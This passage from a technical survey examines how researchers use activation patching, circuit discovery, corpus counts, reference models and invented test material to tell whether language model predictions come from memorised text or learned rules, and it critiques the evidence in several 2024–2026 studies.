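Suppose a model gives "or" a probability of 0.60 (an invented number) after "Either Socrates is mortal". We patch the position of "Either" with vectors from "Perhaps Socrates is mortal", assuming "Either" and "Perhaps" are each a single token.

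| Where the patch goes in | Probability of "or" |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.60 |
| Before the first layer | 0.05 |
| After layer 4 | 0.12 |
| After layer 8 | 0.57 |
| After the last layer | 0.60 |

Patching before the first layer is the same as swapping the word in the text. Patching after the last layer has no effect, because no later position reads that vector. The jump from 0.12 to 0.57 means that later positions took in most of the information they use from "either" in layers 5 to 8. A token swap measures the word's total effect but doesn't show which layers use it.

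The collected information is then stored at other positions. A patch at "is" after layer 8 might lower the probability of "or" because the vector there now carries information from "either". The effect of patching a position is therefore certain to come from the token at that position only if the patch is made before the first layer.

A patch also replaces everything in the vector at once. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) patched the second "John" in IOI sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They replaced its vectors at layers 3 to 5 of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with vectors from a sentence that had "Alice" in that place. Before the patch, the logit for "Mary" was 3.79 higher than the logit for "John". After it, the logit for "John" was 0.33 higher. Random vectors of the same length gave almost the same result,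 0.34, so the patch worked by destroying the original state, and the name "Alice" hardly mattered. Dahiya and Blondin point out that one can't tell from such a patch whether the lost information was the repetition, the name itself or something else.

Patching one position at a time also misses redundant information, just as removing one token at a time does.

### Testing every recited token

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, used patching to test each token of a recitation separately. They resumed training Pythia models from saved checkpoints and inserted new sequences into the data at regular intervals, so that they would know exactly what a model had memorised. They collected 100 sequences of 256 tokens from texts published after the Pile's cut-off date, and made a shuffled version of each. They also trained a control model from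 the same checkpoint on the same data without the insertions.

The patching experiment used 50 of these sequences, some of them shuffled, and 160-million-parameter models. Huang and colleagues call the whole prompt that starts a recitation the trigger. They didn't choose likely trigger tokens in advance but searched through every position and layer of the prompt. For the $t$-th recited token, the procedure is:

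1. Give the model the trigger followed by the $t-1$ tokens it has already recited.
2. Replace the vector at one trigger position and one layer with the vector from the same place in a random text from the Pile.
3. Check whether the model still predicts the memorised token.
4. Repeat with other random texts, and then at every other position and layer of the trigger.

Let $q_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ that change the predicted token. The causal dependency score is the largest of these shares:

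$$d_t = \max_l q_l$$

If the most sensitive location changes the token in 70% of cases, the score is 0.7. (The paper prints the formula as $1 - \max_l p_l$, where $p_l$ is the share of replacements that leave the memorised token in place. That would give 0 whenever any location is harmless, so the maximum should presumably be a minimum, which makes the two formulas equal.)

The score for the first recited token is 1 by definition, because the model computes that token from the last position of the trigger, and replacing the final vector there replaces the prediction. After that, the share of recited tokens that depend on the trigger falls with each step. Tokens that don't depend on it often depend on nearby words in ways that resemble grammar. For example, a direct object depends on the verb before it, and a closing parenthesis depends on the opening one.

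In sequences without a clear structure, the recited tokens depended on more trigger tokens, and these were relatively rare words. This fits Stoehr and colleagues' finding that one attention head in a low layer of GPT-Neo attends mainly to rare tokens. The head's attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with the token's frequency across the whole corpus. They suggest that the model might identify a paragraph by its set of rare words and use this to look up the rest.

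However, the evidence for a lookup is indirect. The correlation covers all the paragraphs, memorised or not, so the head seems to respond to rare words in general. Stoehr and colleagues identified the head by the size of its gradients, but when they patched activations at the most disruptive token, the results implicated other components.

Huang and colleagues also found that most of the dependencies involve the middle layers. At layer 4, recited tokens that depended on the trigger still had one dependency on average. They conclude that the trigger consists of abstract states spread over several positions, and that no single state encodes the whole passage. A check on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 50 memorised sequences from its original training data, gave similar results.

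The layer alone is weak evidence for abstraction, since a vector in a middle layer can still contain the identity of its word. Edits to the text give more direct evidence. The 6.9-billion-parameter model continued the opening sentence of the first *Harry Potter* book correctly when "Oak Street" replaced "Privet Drive". It also did so when "delighted to assert" replaced "proud to say" and the address changed slightly. But it failed to do so when "glad" replaced "proud", or when the family's name became "Kingsley". These are selected examples, but in general, replacements with a similar meaning were more likely than random ones to preserve the recitation. A token's score therefore depends heavily on the replacement, even among replacements with roughly the same meaning.

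### Where the other tokens come from

Huang and colleagues argue that if a recited token doesn't depend on the trigger, the model may not have memorised that token. It may have memorised only some of the passage's tokens and reconstructed the rest by ordinary language modelling, just as any model could predict a closing parenthesis.

The patches leave open another explanation, which is redundancy within the trigger. If either of two rare names is enough to recall the passage, patching only one of them gives that name a score of 0.

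The trigger's information also travels through the recited text. At step 20, the input contains 19 tokens that the model produced because of the trigger, and the patches leave them in place. Suppose a model has memorised a 40-token passage as a chain, recalling each token from the five before it. Patching the trigger can then change only the first five predictions, so the score is 0 from the sixth token onwards, even though all 40 tokens come from memory.

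In Pearl's terms, the experiment measures the direct effect of the trigger while the recited tokens stay fixed. Stoehr and colleagues measured the total effect, since their model wrote a new continuation after each change. The two results are therefore compatible. Replacing "email" can make the model depart from the memorised passage at the sixth token, even if it would still predict the thirtieth correctly when given the first 29.

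The control model is a better test of ordinary language modelling because it wasn't trained on the inserted sequences. In a separate experiment on 2,000 tokens from 120 recited sequences, it correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens, so memorisation isn't needed to explain those predictions. The share is probably higher for normal text, since the sample included shuffled sequences, but predicting most of the sampled tokens did require something learned from the inserted sequences.

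A low dependency score thus does not show on its own whether the model being studied used a memory, so one would also need the control model's prediction for the same token. When the score is 0 and the control model also predicts the token, ordinary language modelling is a good explanation. If the control model fails, the model being studied has probably used a memory that the recited text or a redundant part of the trigger can activate.

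There is some evidence that recited text can trigger the rest of a memorised passage. Huang and colleagues tested methods meant to make GPT-Neo 125M forget memorised passages. After one method removed selected neurons, the model no longer continued Shakespeare's first sonnet from the original opening. But when the prompt included a few more lines of the poem, the model completed the lines that followed. The added lines therefore helped trigger the continuation, though they may not be enough by themselves, because the prompt still contained the opening.

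A cleaner test would replace the whole trigger with unrelated text, keep the recited tokens, and compare the two models. If only the model trained on the passage continued it, the recited tokens would be enough to trigger the rest of it.

Huang and colleagues also ran a model that had memorised the passage and a control model on the same trigger, then patched the control model by copying in vectors from the first. Copying the vectors at the last layer made the control model produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases. But no patch at a single layer reliably produced four memorised tokens in a row, which supports the view that no one state contains the passage.

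They then asked whether the control model's own components could do part of the work. For each layer, they compared copying the *output* of the feed-forward network with copying only its *input*, so that the control model's weights had to compute the output. The measure is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of cases in which the control model produces the memorised token, and "none" means that the network's input and output both stay as they were. With invented shares of 0.10 for "none", 0.40 for the input and 0.60 for the output, $R$ is 0.6. It was above 0.5 for most feed-forward networks and, in the corresponding test, for most attention blocks. It fell to about 0.3 in a few low layers, which probably store some of what the model memorised.

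So recitation relies largely on components that the model also uses for other text. This matters to anyone hoping to delete a memory by removing one component. However, it doesn't show that a model could predict the recited tokens without the memory. Huang and colleagues excluded the tokens that the control model got right by itself, and to predict the rest, the control model needed a vector from the model that had seen the passage.

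### Starting a recitation and continuing it

The tokens that start a recitation may differ from those that sustain it if the recited text itself helps keep the recitation going. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied the two stages separately in GPT-Neo 125M. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could recite, then removed tokens from the end of each opening until the model no longer followed the memorised text. This showed them where a single token determines whether the model recites the passage or produces new text.

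One memorised biography begins by calling its subject a South Korean fencer. The next token in the memorised text is a full stop, but the model predicts "who". To study how recitation starts, Lasy and colleagues paired this opening with a similar one about a sprinter, which the model hasn't memorised and after which it predicts a full stop. To study how recitation continues, they used a single opening twice, followed once by the memorised token and once by the token the model predicts.

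They then looked for the connections between components that account for the difference within each pair. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and kept the smallest set that reproduced at least 85% of the difference. This set had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model, for the start of a recitation and 14 for the continuation.

Patching the larger circuit's connections with activations from the other branch also disrupted the continuation, reducing the share of cases in which the model chose the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The 14-connection circuit, however, reproduced only 41% of the difference at the start of a recitation. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the components that start a recitation can also maintain it, but those that only maintain it can't start one.

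It is less clear that these circuits are about memory. At the start, the activations that push the model towards the memorised full stop come from a text it hasn't memorised. The circuit may just determine whether the model predicts a full stop or "who" in a biography. In the continuation test, one branch might read "is a Polish weightlifter." and the other "is a Polish weightlifter who". Anyone who knows English would expect "He" after the first and a verb after the second, even without having memorised the article. The two texts also differ only in their last token, which could explain why 14 connections are enough.

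The same forks in texts the model hasn't memorised would provide a useful comparison. Lasy and colleagues warn that the circuits may be products of how they built the pairs. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers patched in zeros or average activations instead of activations from the paired texts.

They found it easier to stop a recitation than to induce one, and think this contradicts Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorised paragraphs harder to disrupt than others. But both findings can be true, because the first compares stopping a recitation with starting one, while the second compares memorised text with text the model hasn't memorised.

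As the forks show, attribution depends heavily on the chosen target. The full stop before "He" may get most of the credit for that word, because it determines that a new sentence begins. The name at the start of the article may matter more for a later fact, such as the year the weightlifter competed. A single score for the whole recitation would mix these two effects.

### Tokens that identify a passage only together

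Sometimes no single token identifies a passage. Suppose a model has memorised four short texts, and the next token depends on two words in the opening:

| Words in the opening | Next token |
|---|---|
| red, north | seven |
| red, south | nine |
| blue, north | nine |
| blue, south | seven |

Given only "red" or only "north", "seven" and "nine" are equally likely. But swapping either word for its alternative changes the answer completely. Each word scores 1 by swaps and 0 when added to a blank opening, an even wider gap than the one between removal and addition in the earlier two-token example.

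Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at Delft, calls the number of opening tokens needed jointly the *K-arity* of a dataset. It is $K$ if, for every position $t$ in the continuation,

$$H\big(x_t \mid x_{\varphi_1(t)}, \dots, x_{\varphi_K(t)}, t\big) = 0$$

and no smaller selection of these tokens is enough. $H$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the token $x_t$ once we know the position $t$ and the tokens at the $K$ places $\varphi_1(t)$ to $\varphi_K(t)$ in the opening. In the table above, $K$ is 2.

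The thesis describes experiments on small GPT-2-style models trained on artificial datasets with known rules. In one experiment, the opening always held 240 bits of information, but its length ranged from 120 tokens with a vocabulary of 4 to 24 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024. The models memorised the continuations faster when the vocabulary was larger and the opening shorter. Each dataset had 2,000 sequences. With the largest vocabulary, one opening token narrows these down to the right sequence and about two others, and a second token nearly always identifies the right one. With the smallest, it takes five tokens to narrow them down that far. Models therefore seem to memorise a passage more easily when a few tokens are enough to identify it.

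K-arity also predicted the order in which models memorised the artificial datasets. In natural language, however, changing how hard a passage was to identify made no detectable difference, which Álvarez Lucendo attributes to the many redundant clues in ordinary text.

Redundancy is a problem for attribution even in random text. Another experiment in the thesis used 6,000 sequences, each opening with 50 random tokens from a vocabulary of 100. If a model had to identify a sequence from its opening alone, one token would match about 60 other sequences and two would match 0.6 on average, so almost any three would be enough. A model that used many of the 19,600 possible three-token combinations could still produce the passage after losing any one token, so all 50 tokens would score close to zero.

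K-arity describes the data, so it doesn't show which combination of tokens a trained model uses. Finding that out requires changing several tokens together, which Stoehr and colleagues didn't do.

### Guessing and recalling

Some continuations that look memorised already appear in the prompt. For example, the opening of the notice about "three actions in your inbox" includes that phrase and ends just before it occurs again, so the model can copy the next few words.

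*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, AAAI 2026) classifies memorised sequences, meaning those for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. It labels a sequence *Guess* if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if the continuation overlaps heavily with the opening, and labels all others *Recall*.

To check whether these labels correspond to different processing, they trained small image-recognition networks to predict a sequence's class from the model's attention weights. A third class held sequences the model hadn't memorised. They treated the weights in each layer as a 64-by-64 image of which token attends to which. The lowest-scoring class reached 89.0%, against 64.7% under an earlier scheme with four classes. Four classes are harder to tell apart than three, but after correcting for chance the scores are still about 84% and 53%.

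A high score doesn't by itself show that the model has two ways of memorising, because the labels come from the text, and repetitive text may well produce a distinctive attention pattern whether or not the model has memorised it. The location of the differences is more useful for attribution. They were strongest for Guess in the lower layers, where tokens in the continuation attend to matching places in the opening, and for Recall in the last layers, between each token and the few before it.

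Single-token attribution should work fairly well for Guess, since each copied token has an identifiable source. An experimenter can change that source and see whether the copy changes. The rare-token head may also belong mainly to the Guess class. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the sequences in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, which often repeats itself, and they doubt that the finding extends to all memorised text.

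For Recall, the nearest tokens would probably get most of the credit, and later in the passage these are tokens the model has just recited. Like Huang and colleagues, Dentan and colleagues interpret this as the model filling the gaps between a few remembered tokens. But their method keeps only the attention patterns that distinguish Recall from the other classes, one of which is text the model hasn't memorised. For that text, the distinctive patterns were in the middle layers. They accept that recall involves different abilities from the model's general ones, so it is harder to describe the gap-filling as ordinary language modelling. A chain of remembered tokens, each recalled from the few before it, would fit the pattern at least as well.

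Attention patterns can't show which of these explanations is right, because a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the output. Dentan and colleagues describe their evidence as indirect and suggest switching off attention separately for each class. If blocking short-range attention in the last layers stopped the model from reciting Recall passages but didn't affect its predictions on new text, those connections would have a more specific function than ordinary language modelling.

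## Deciding what counts as memorised and what counts as a rule

Suppose two models read "The boys" and prefer "greet" to "greets" by 5 logits. Changing "boys" to "boy" removes the whole preference in both models, so "boys" gets the same score in each. But one model may have stored the phrase "the boys greet" from its training text, while the other has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs. The scores can match because reciting a phrase and applying a local grammar rule both depend strongly on the words just before the predicted one.

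A fragment is memorised if the model continues it because it met that sequence in training. A prediction is rule-based if it survives when new tokens fill the pattern. The first depends on the model's training history and the second on its behaviour on other inputs, but an attribution score describes only one prediction on one text. Refining the score therefore won't distinguish a model that memorised the fragment from one that applies a rule, and we need further evidence from the training corpus, a second model or new text.

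### Counts in the training corpus

The simplest check is to look the phrase up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, do this for individual tokens in a model's step-by-step answers. Their method, STIM, takes the 20 most probable candidates for the next token and checks whether the more probable ones are also more frequent in the training corpus in a similar context. The local version of the score is

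$$\text{STIM}_{\text{local}}(x) = \rho\big(\{P(x_i \mid p)\}_{i=1}^{20},\; \{f([w; x_i])\}_{i=1}^{20}\big)$$

where $P(x_i \mid p)$ is the model's probability for candidate $x_i$ and $f$ is a corpus count. The context $w$ is the longest run of words just before the chosen token $x$ that also precedes $x$ somewhere in the corpus. The rank correlation $\rho$ compares the two orderings and lies between −1 and 1.

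STIM also has a long-range score, which counts how often each candidate occurs together with the five most influential tokens of the prompt, and a mid-range score, which uses influential tokens from the answer so far. An attribution method picks these tokens, so STIM relies on attribution and adds corpus counts to it.

In one example, the model miscounted a list of fruit and wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The wrong "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. "Appearing 5" is common in the corpus, which suggests that the model wrote a familiar phrase instead of counting.

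Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B Instruct, whose training corpus is public and searchable, on word problems, formulas, counting and capitalising book titles. They also tested unusual versions of each task, for example with numbers in base 2. They used GPT-4o to mark which tokens were wrong in the first faulty step of each failed answer. The local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of these tokens, depending on the task. The token with the highest STIM score was one of the wrong tokens in about 30% of the faulty steps, compared with about 14% for a randomly chosen token.

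Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on the ordinary versions of the tasks, but lower scores on the unusual versions, so a high score doesn't in itself indicate an error. Li and colleagues conclude that memorised patterns help when the question resembles the training data and do harm when it doesn't.

A high score doesn't establish memorisation either. Plural verbs are frequent after "the boys" because writers follow the rules of English, so a model that had learned only the rule would also give higher probabilities to the more frequent candidates. The local score has another weakness, because the length of $w$ depends on the chosen token. Suppose the model chooses its most probable candidate, and the corpus contains that candidate once after $w$ and none of the other 19 there. The correlation is then 0.38, however the model ranks the others. This may partly explain why the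 local score is so often the highest.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, takes the comparison with the corpus further by fitting explicit rules to a model's predictions. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens. Each rule keeps, drops or replaces with a wildcard each of the last few tokens, then looks up what followed the resulting pattern in training. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule could ignore which word stands in the middle:

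$$R(t) = \frac{\#\{\text{the} * \text{dog}\; t\}}{\#\{\text{the} * \text{dog}\; *\}}$$

Here # is the number of matches in the training text and * stands for any token. The rule makes the same prediction after "the purple dog", even if that phrase never occurred in training. It consists entirely of corpus counts but still passes the test of new tokens, at least in the position marked *.

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and compared its top prediction with that of the rules on about 22,000 tokens from new stories. Each rule used at most seven tokens of context.

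| Rule | Same top prediction as the model |
|---|---|
| Longest recent context found in the training text | 56.7% |
| Best-fitting rule that keeps only the last few tokens | 65.6% |
| Best-fitting rule that can also drop tokens | 71.1% |
| Best-fitting rule that can also use wildcards | 78.0% |

On Wikipedia, the best-fitting rules agreed with a larger model's predictions 68% of the time. But only the first row uses a rule fixed in advance. In the other rows, Nguyen looks at the model's prediction and then picks the rule that comes closest to it, with 378 rules to choose from in the last row. Some of the agreement must come from having so many options, so Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them.

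The rules tended to fit well where five models, trained on the same data in different orders, made similar predictions. This was true even for contexts that were rare in training, so a low count alone doesn't mean that a prediction lacks a statistical basis.

Nguyen also found a sign that a model is memorising, though it doesn't identify which predictions are memorised. When a model with 1.4 billion parameters began to overfit, its predictions from only the last few tokens got worse, on both training text and new text. Nguyen interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorise long contexts at the expense of statistics about short ones.

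### A model that has seen less

Corpus counts show what a model could have learned from, whereas a second model can show what difference the text made. Huang and colleagues used a control model in this way to find recited tokens that any model could predict. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, turn the comparison into a score for each position:

$$\omega_t = \log \frac{P(x_t)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t)}$$

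where $P(x_t)$ is the probability that the model under study gives the token at position $t$ after reading the text before it. $P_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$ is the same probability from a reference model, which knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to this sequence.

Their example is the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.95 and the reference gives it 0.94, the score is 0.01, because anyone would expect "is" there. If the model gives a digit of the number a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.10, the score is 2.20. An attribution method could give the words "phone number" a lot of credit for both tokens, but only predicting the digit requires having seen Alice's number.

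To check the score, Zhang and colleagues compared models trained with and without particular sequences and found the positions where including the sequence raised the probability most. Scores from a pair of Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters predicted these positions in the 6.9-billion-parameter model with an ROC AUC of 0.95. The model's own confidence reached only 0.48, about chance, so a high probability is almost no evidence of whether a token depends on having seen the sequence.

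For a Qwen3 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, runs of consecutive positive scores averaged 1.64 positions, and 60.8% of the runs contained only one. If each position were positive or not independently of its neighbours, that share of single-position runs would give the same average, $1/0.608 = 1.64$. The run lengths are therefore not evidence that positive positions cluster into fragments, or that memory works in bursts of one or two tokens. The runs also include tiny positive values, and Zhang and colleagues warn that run lengths don't measure the lengths of memorised spans.

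The total score is more concentrated. Across twelve model-dataset combinations, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the positive total. On natural text, positions with positive scores were 7.7 times as likely as others to lie within a 20-token passage that the model reproduced word for word.

The weak point is the reference, because the score measures whatever the model has learned and the reference hasn't, which can include a rule. A model trained further on arithmetic may get better at addition, and its scores on the digits of new sums will then be positive although it has memorised none of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single high score can reflect legitimate learning, so they don't label individual tokens as memorised. A reference trained on everything except the sequence being scored would solve this, but would require training another model for every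 sequence.

### Continuations that are probable anyway

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid the second model by comparing the same model's predictions after different openings. A training sequence with opening $p$ and continuation $s$ counts as memorised only if

$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

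Here $P(s)$ is the average probability of the continuation after openings drawn at random from the training data (5,000 in the main experiments). The first condition is the usual test of memorisation, and the second removes continuations that are likely even without this particular opening. For instance, a model may predict "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by" because that placeholder name is common everywhere.

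The researchers compared the ratio with counterfactual memorisation, which is how much a sequence's log probability falls when the sequence is left out of the training data. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, then retrained it 50 times, each time without one sequence. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71.

They then applied the test to LLaMA and OPT models. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. Even in a benchmark of sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed. Reproducing a training text word for word is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised it, particularly when the continuation is as short as a name.

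However, the test only separates memorised continuations from those that are probable by default, so it can mistake the use of a rule for memorisation. Suppose a model has learned to add. It gives "5485" a probability near 1 after "3012+2473=" but an extremely low probability after random text. The ratio of these probabilities is enormous, so if the sum was in the training data, the test classifies it as memorised although the model worked it out. Leaving that one sum out of training would reveal the mistake, because the model would still get it right. The comparison with counterfactual memorisation couldn't expose this problem because all 50 continuations were names of people, places and the like, which no general rule predicts.

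The threshold $n$ also has to be set for each model. Tiwari and colleagues set it to the average ratio for continuations known to be easy to predict, but this choice doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. They developed the test for base models and warn that instruction tuning could bias the estimate of $P(s)$.

### New material

Testing for a rule requires cases where a stored phrase can't help. German definite articles offer something close to this, because one word often serves several grammatical purposes:

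| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, look for a small change to a model's weights that makes it prefer a different article in one of these slots, then measure its effect on the others. If the model chooses articles by gender and case, the change should stay in its slot or spread along a row or column. If the model mainly associates words with contexts, a change from "der" to "die" should also appear in unrelated slots that contain "der".

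In GermanBERT, a change learned from the feminine genitive "der" and the feminine accusative "die" raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in the feminine genitive and 1.40 points in the feminine dative. The probability also rose by 0.66 points in the masculine nominative, which shares neither gender nor case with the slots used for training, and by 0.18 points in text without articles.

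The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. Among changes involving the same two articles, the largest overlap averaged 75% to 90% across the six models, compared with 38.9% for control changes involving different articles. They concluded that a purely rule-based account is unlikely, though the probabilities followed a mixture of grammatical and word-based patterns. LLaMA, the largest model at 3.2 billion parameters, showed less spillover than the others.

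The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model that worked out gender and case perfectly would still have to produce the word "die", and it might use the same output weights to do so in every slot. Strengthening those weights would make "die" more likely everywhere, so we would expect the overlap from this shared last step, whatever happens before it. Drechsel and colleagues also kept the changes small to avoid damaging the models, so most of the shifts were below one percentage point.

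An invented noun would give a more direct test. One could show a model "der Flonk" as the subject of a sentence and check whether it writes "dem Flonk" after "mit" ("with"), which requires the dative. No stored phrase contains "Flonk", so the model would have to use the noun's gender and the case to get the article right.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, go further and invent languages. In one task, they give a model a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, describe them as the building blocks of a new language, and ask for a story in it without showing any examples. Because unusual words in a prompt tend to recur in the output, a second prompt includes the same list but asks for a story in ordinary English. A third prompt asks for an English story and has no list. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in 50 stories per prompt.

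| Model | No list | List, English story | List, story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, with reasoning switched on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama, base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The list had only a slight effect on the first three models without the instruction to use it. Llama's results did not differ reliably between the two prompts that included the list. Following the instruction could still amount to copying from the list. In another task, the correct translations share no characters with the prompt, and some models matched the answer key exactly.

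These results show that some models can apply a rule that conflicts with familiar letter patterns. But the rule was in the prompt, so the results don't show whether the models follow rules learned in training. A model that can apply a learned rule to new material may also recite a stored phrase in a particular case, so transfer doesn't show how the model arrived at one familiar-looking prediction.

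### Four ways to complete a fact

Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may predict "Sweden" because it has stored that fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, show what happens when an experiment mixes such cases. Their method, PRISM, uses evidence from outside the prediction to sort examples into four scenarios:

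- *Generic language modelling*: the text doesn't call for a fact.
- *Guesswork*: the model names something of the right type, such as a city, but doesn't give the same answer consistently when the question is rephrased.
- *Heuristics recall*: the model answers consistently about an invented person, so it must be using cues such as the sound of the name.
- *Exact fact recall*: the answer is correct and consistent, the subject is well known, and the filters find no such cue.

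They then applied a version of causal tracing in which the experimenter corrupts the vectors of the subject's name, restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Earlier researchers had found that feed-forward networks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, were decisive, and had taken this to be where models recall facts.

In GPT-2 XL, only exact fact recall clearly showed this pattern, in which the middle layers at the subject matter most. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no position stood out. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the middle layers at the subject again mattered most on average, even though about 67% of the sample didn't support that conclusion.

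A strong effect in one group alone can produce this. Suppose that restoring a state recovers 30% of the lost probability in exact recall and 3% in each of the other two groups. The average is 12%, which still looks like a peak but doesn't describe any of the three groups. The original study used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues judged that the model probably relied on heuristics for 510 of these, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised.

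The subject's importance also varied with the type of prediction. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered the prediction's probability by as much as 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, and had almost no effect for heuristics. An attribution score for the subject averaged over all correct answers would hide these differences.

The sorting by Saynova and colleagues is imperfect. They use the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate what a model has memorised, and they found some questionable examples that their filters had missed. The results also depended on how probable the model's answer was. Still, a small neural network trained on the causal tracing results identified the right scenario in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Interventions therefore carry information about the kind of prediction, but researchers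 must first label examples by other means to interpret it.

### Memorising with the help of the rule

All these tests assume that memory and rules are different things. Saphra and Lopez suggested that they can be intertwined, with memorised phrases serving as a scaffold for a rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) report the reverse dependence in *Reason to Rote*, where the model uses the rule to retrieve what it has memorised.

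They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. One task was adding two four-digit numbers. The example "3012+2473" might have the label 7143 instead of 5485, with every digit different from the true one, so that addition couldn't produce any part of it. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?". To answer by reasoning, the model has to find that Adam's mentor is Drew and then that Drew's crush is Helen. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also answered new questions correctly.

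The addition model learned the rule first. At step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to nearly all the examples with wrong labels, although it had never seen those answers. It began to memorise the wrong labels only after step 5,000. Even then, it kept computing the sum. Du and colleagues applied the output layer to the model's intermediate vectors to see which first digit they favoured. In the second-to-last layer, they favoured the true digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

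A model could compute the sum without using it to answer, so Du and colleagues also intervened. In the question about Adam, the model needs the middle person, Drew, to reason its way to the answer but not to recall a stored one. They removed from the model's vectors the information that linear classifiers could use to identify this person. This made the memorised wrong answers substantially less probable, especially when they removed it at layer 2, though the effect on correct answers to new questions was larger. The circuits for the two kinds of answer also overlapped heavily, and the circuit for new questions appeared to be a subset of the one for memorised answers.

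If this holds generally, asking whether a prediction comes from memory *or* a rule will often be the wrong question. The result also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that recitation relies largely on components that a model uses for other text. But these are small models on artificial tasks, where every memorised answer contradicts a rule that the other 95% of examples follow. A phone number contradicts no rule, so there may be no intermediate result for its recall to depend on. Du and colleagues also point out that in other experiments, models memorised first and generalised later.

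Interventions can still test a joint account. Changing "3012+2473" to "3013+2472" leaves the true sum at 5485 but gives the model an example it hasn't memorised. If the answer changes from 7143 to 5485, the wrong answer depended on those exact numbers. Removing the middle person from the question about Adam instead keeps the wording but disrupts the reasoning. Suppose a memorised answer has a probability of 0.95, and replacing "Adam" with another name lowers it to 0.02, while removing the middle person lowers it to 0.60. The prediction then depends almost entirely on the particular question and partly on the reasoning, so it doesn't have to be classed as only memorised or only rule-based.

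Another test would be to switch off only the components that are in the circuit for memorised answers but not in the circuit for new questions. If the second circuit is a subset of the first, the model should stop giving the memorised wrong answers and still give the correct ones. If the correct answers suffered too, memorisation and the rule would be less separable than the circuits suggest.
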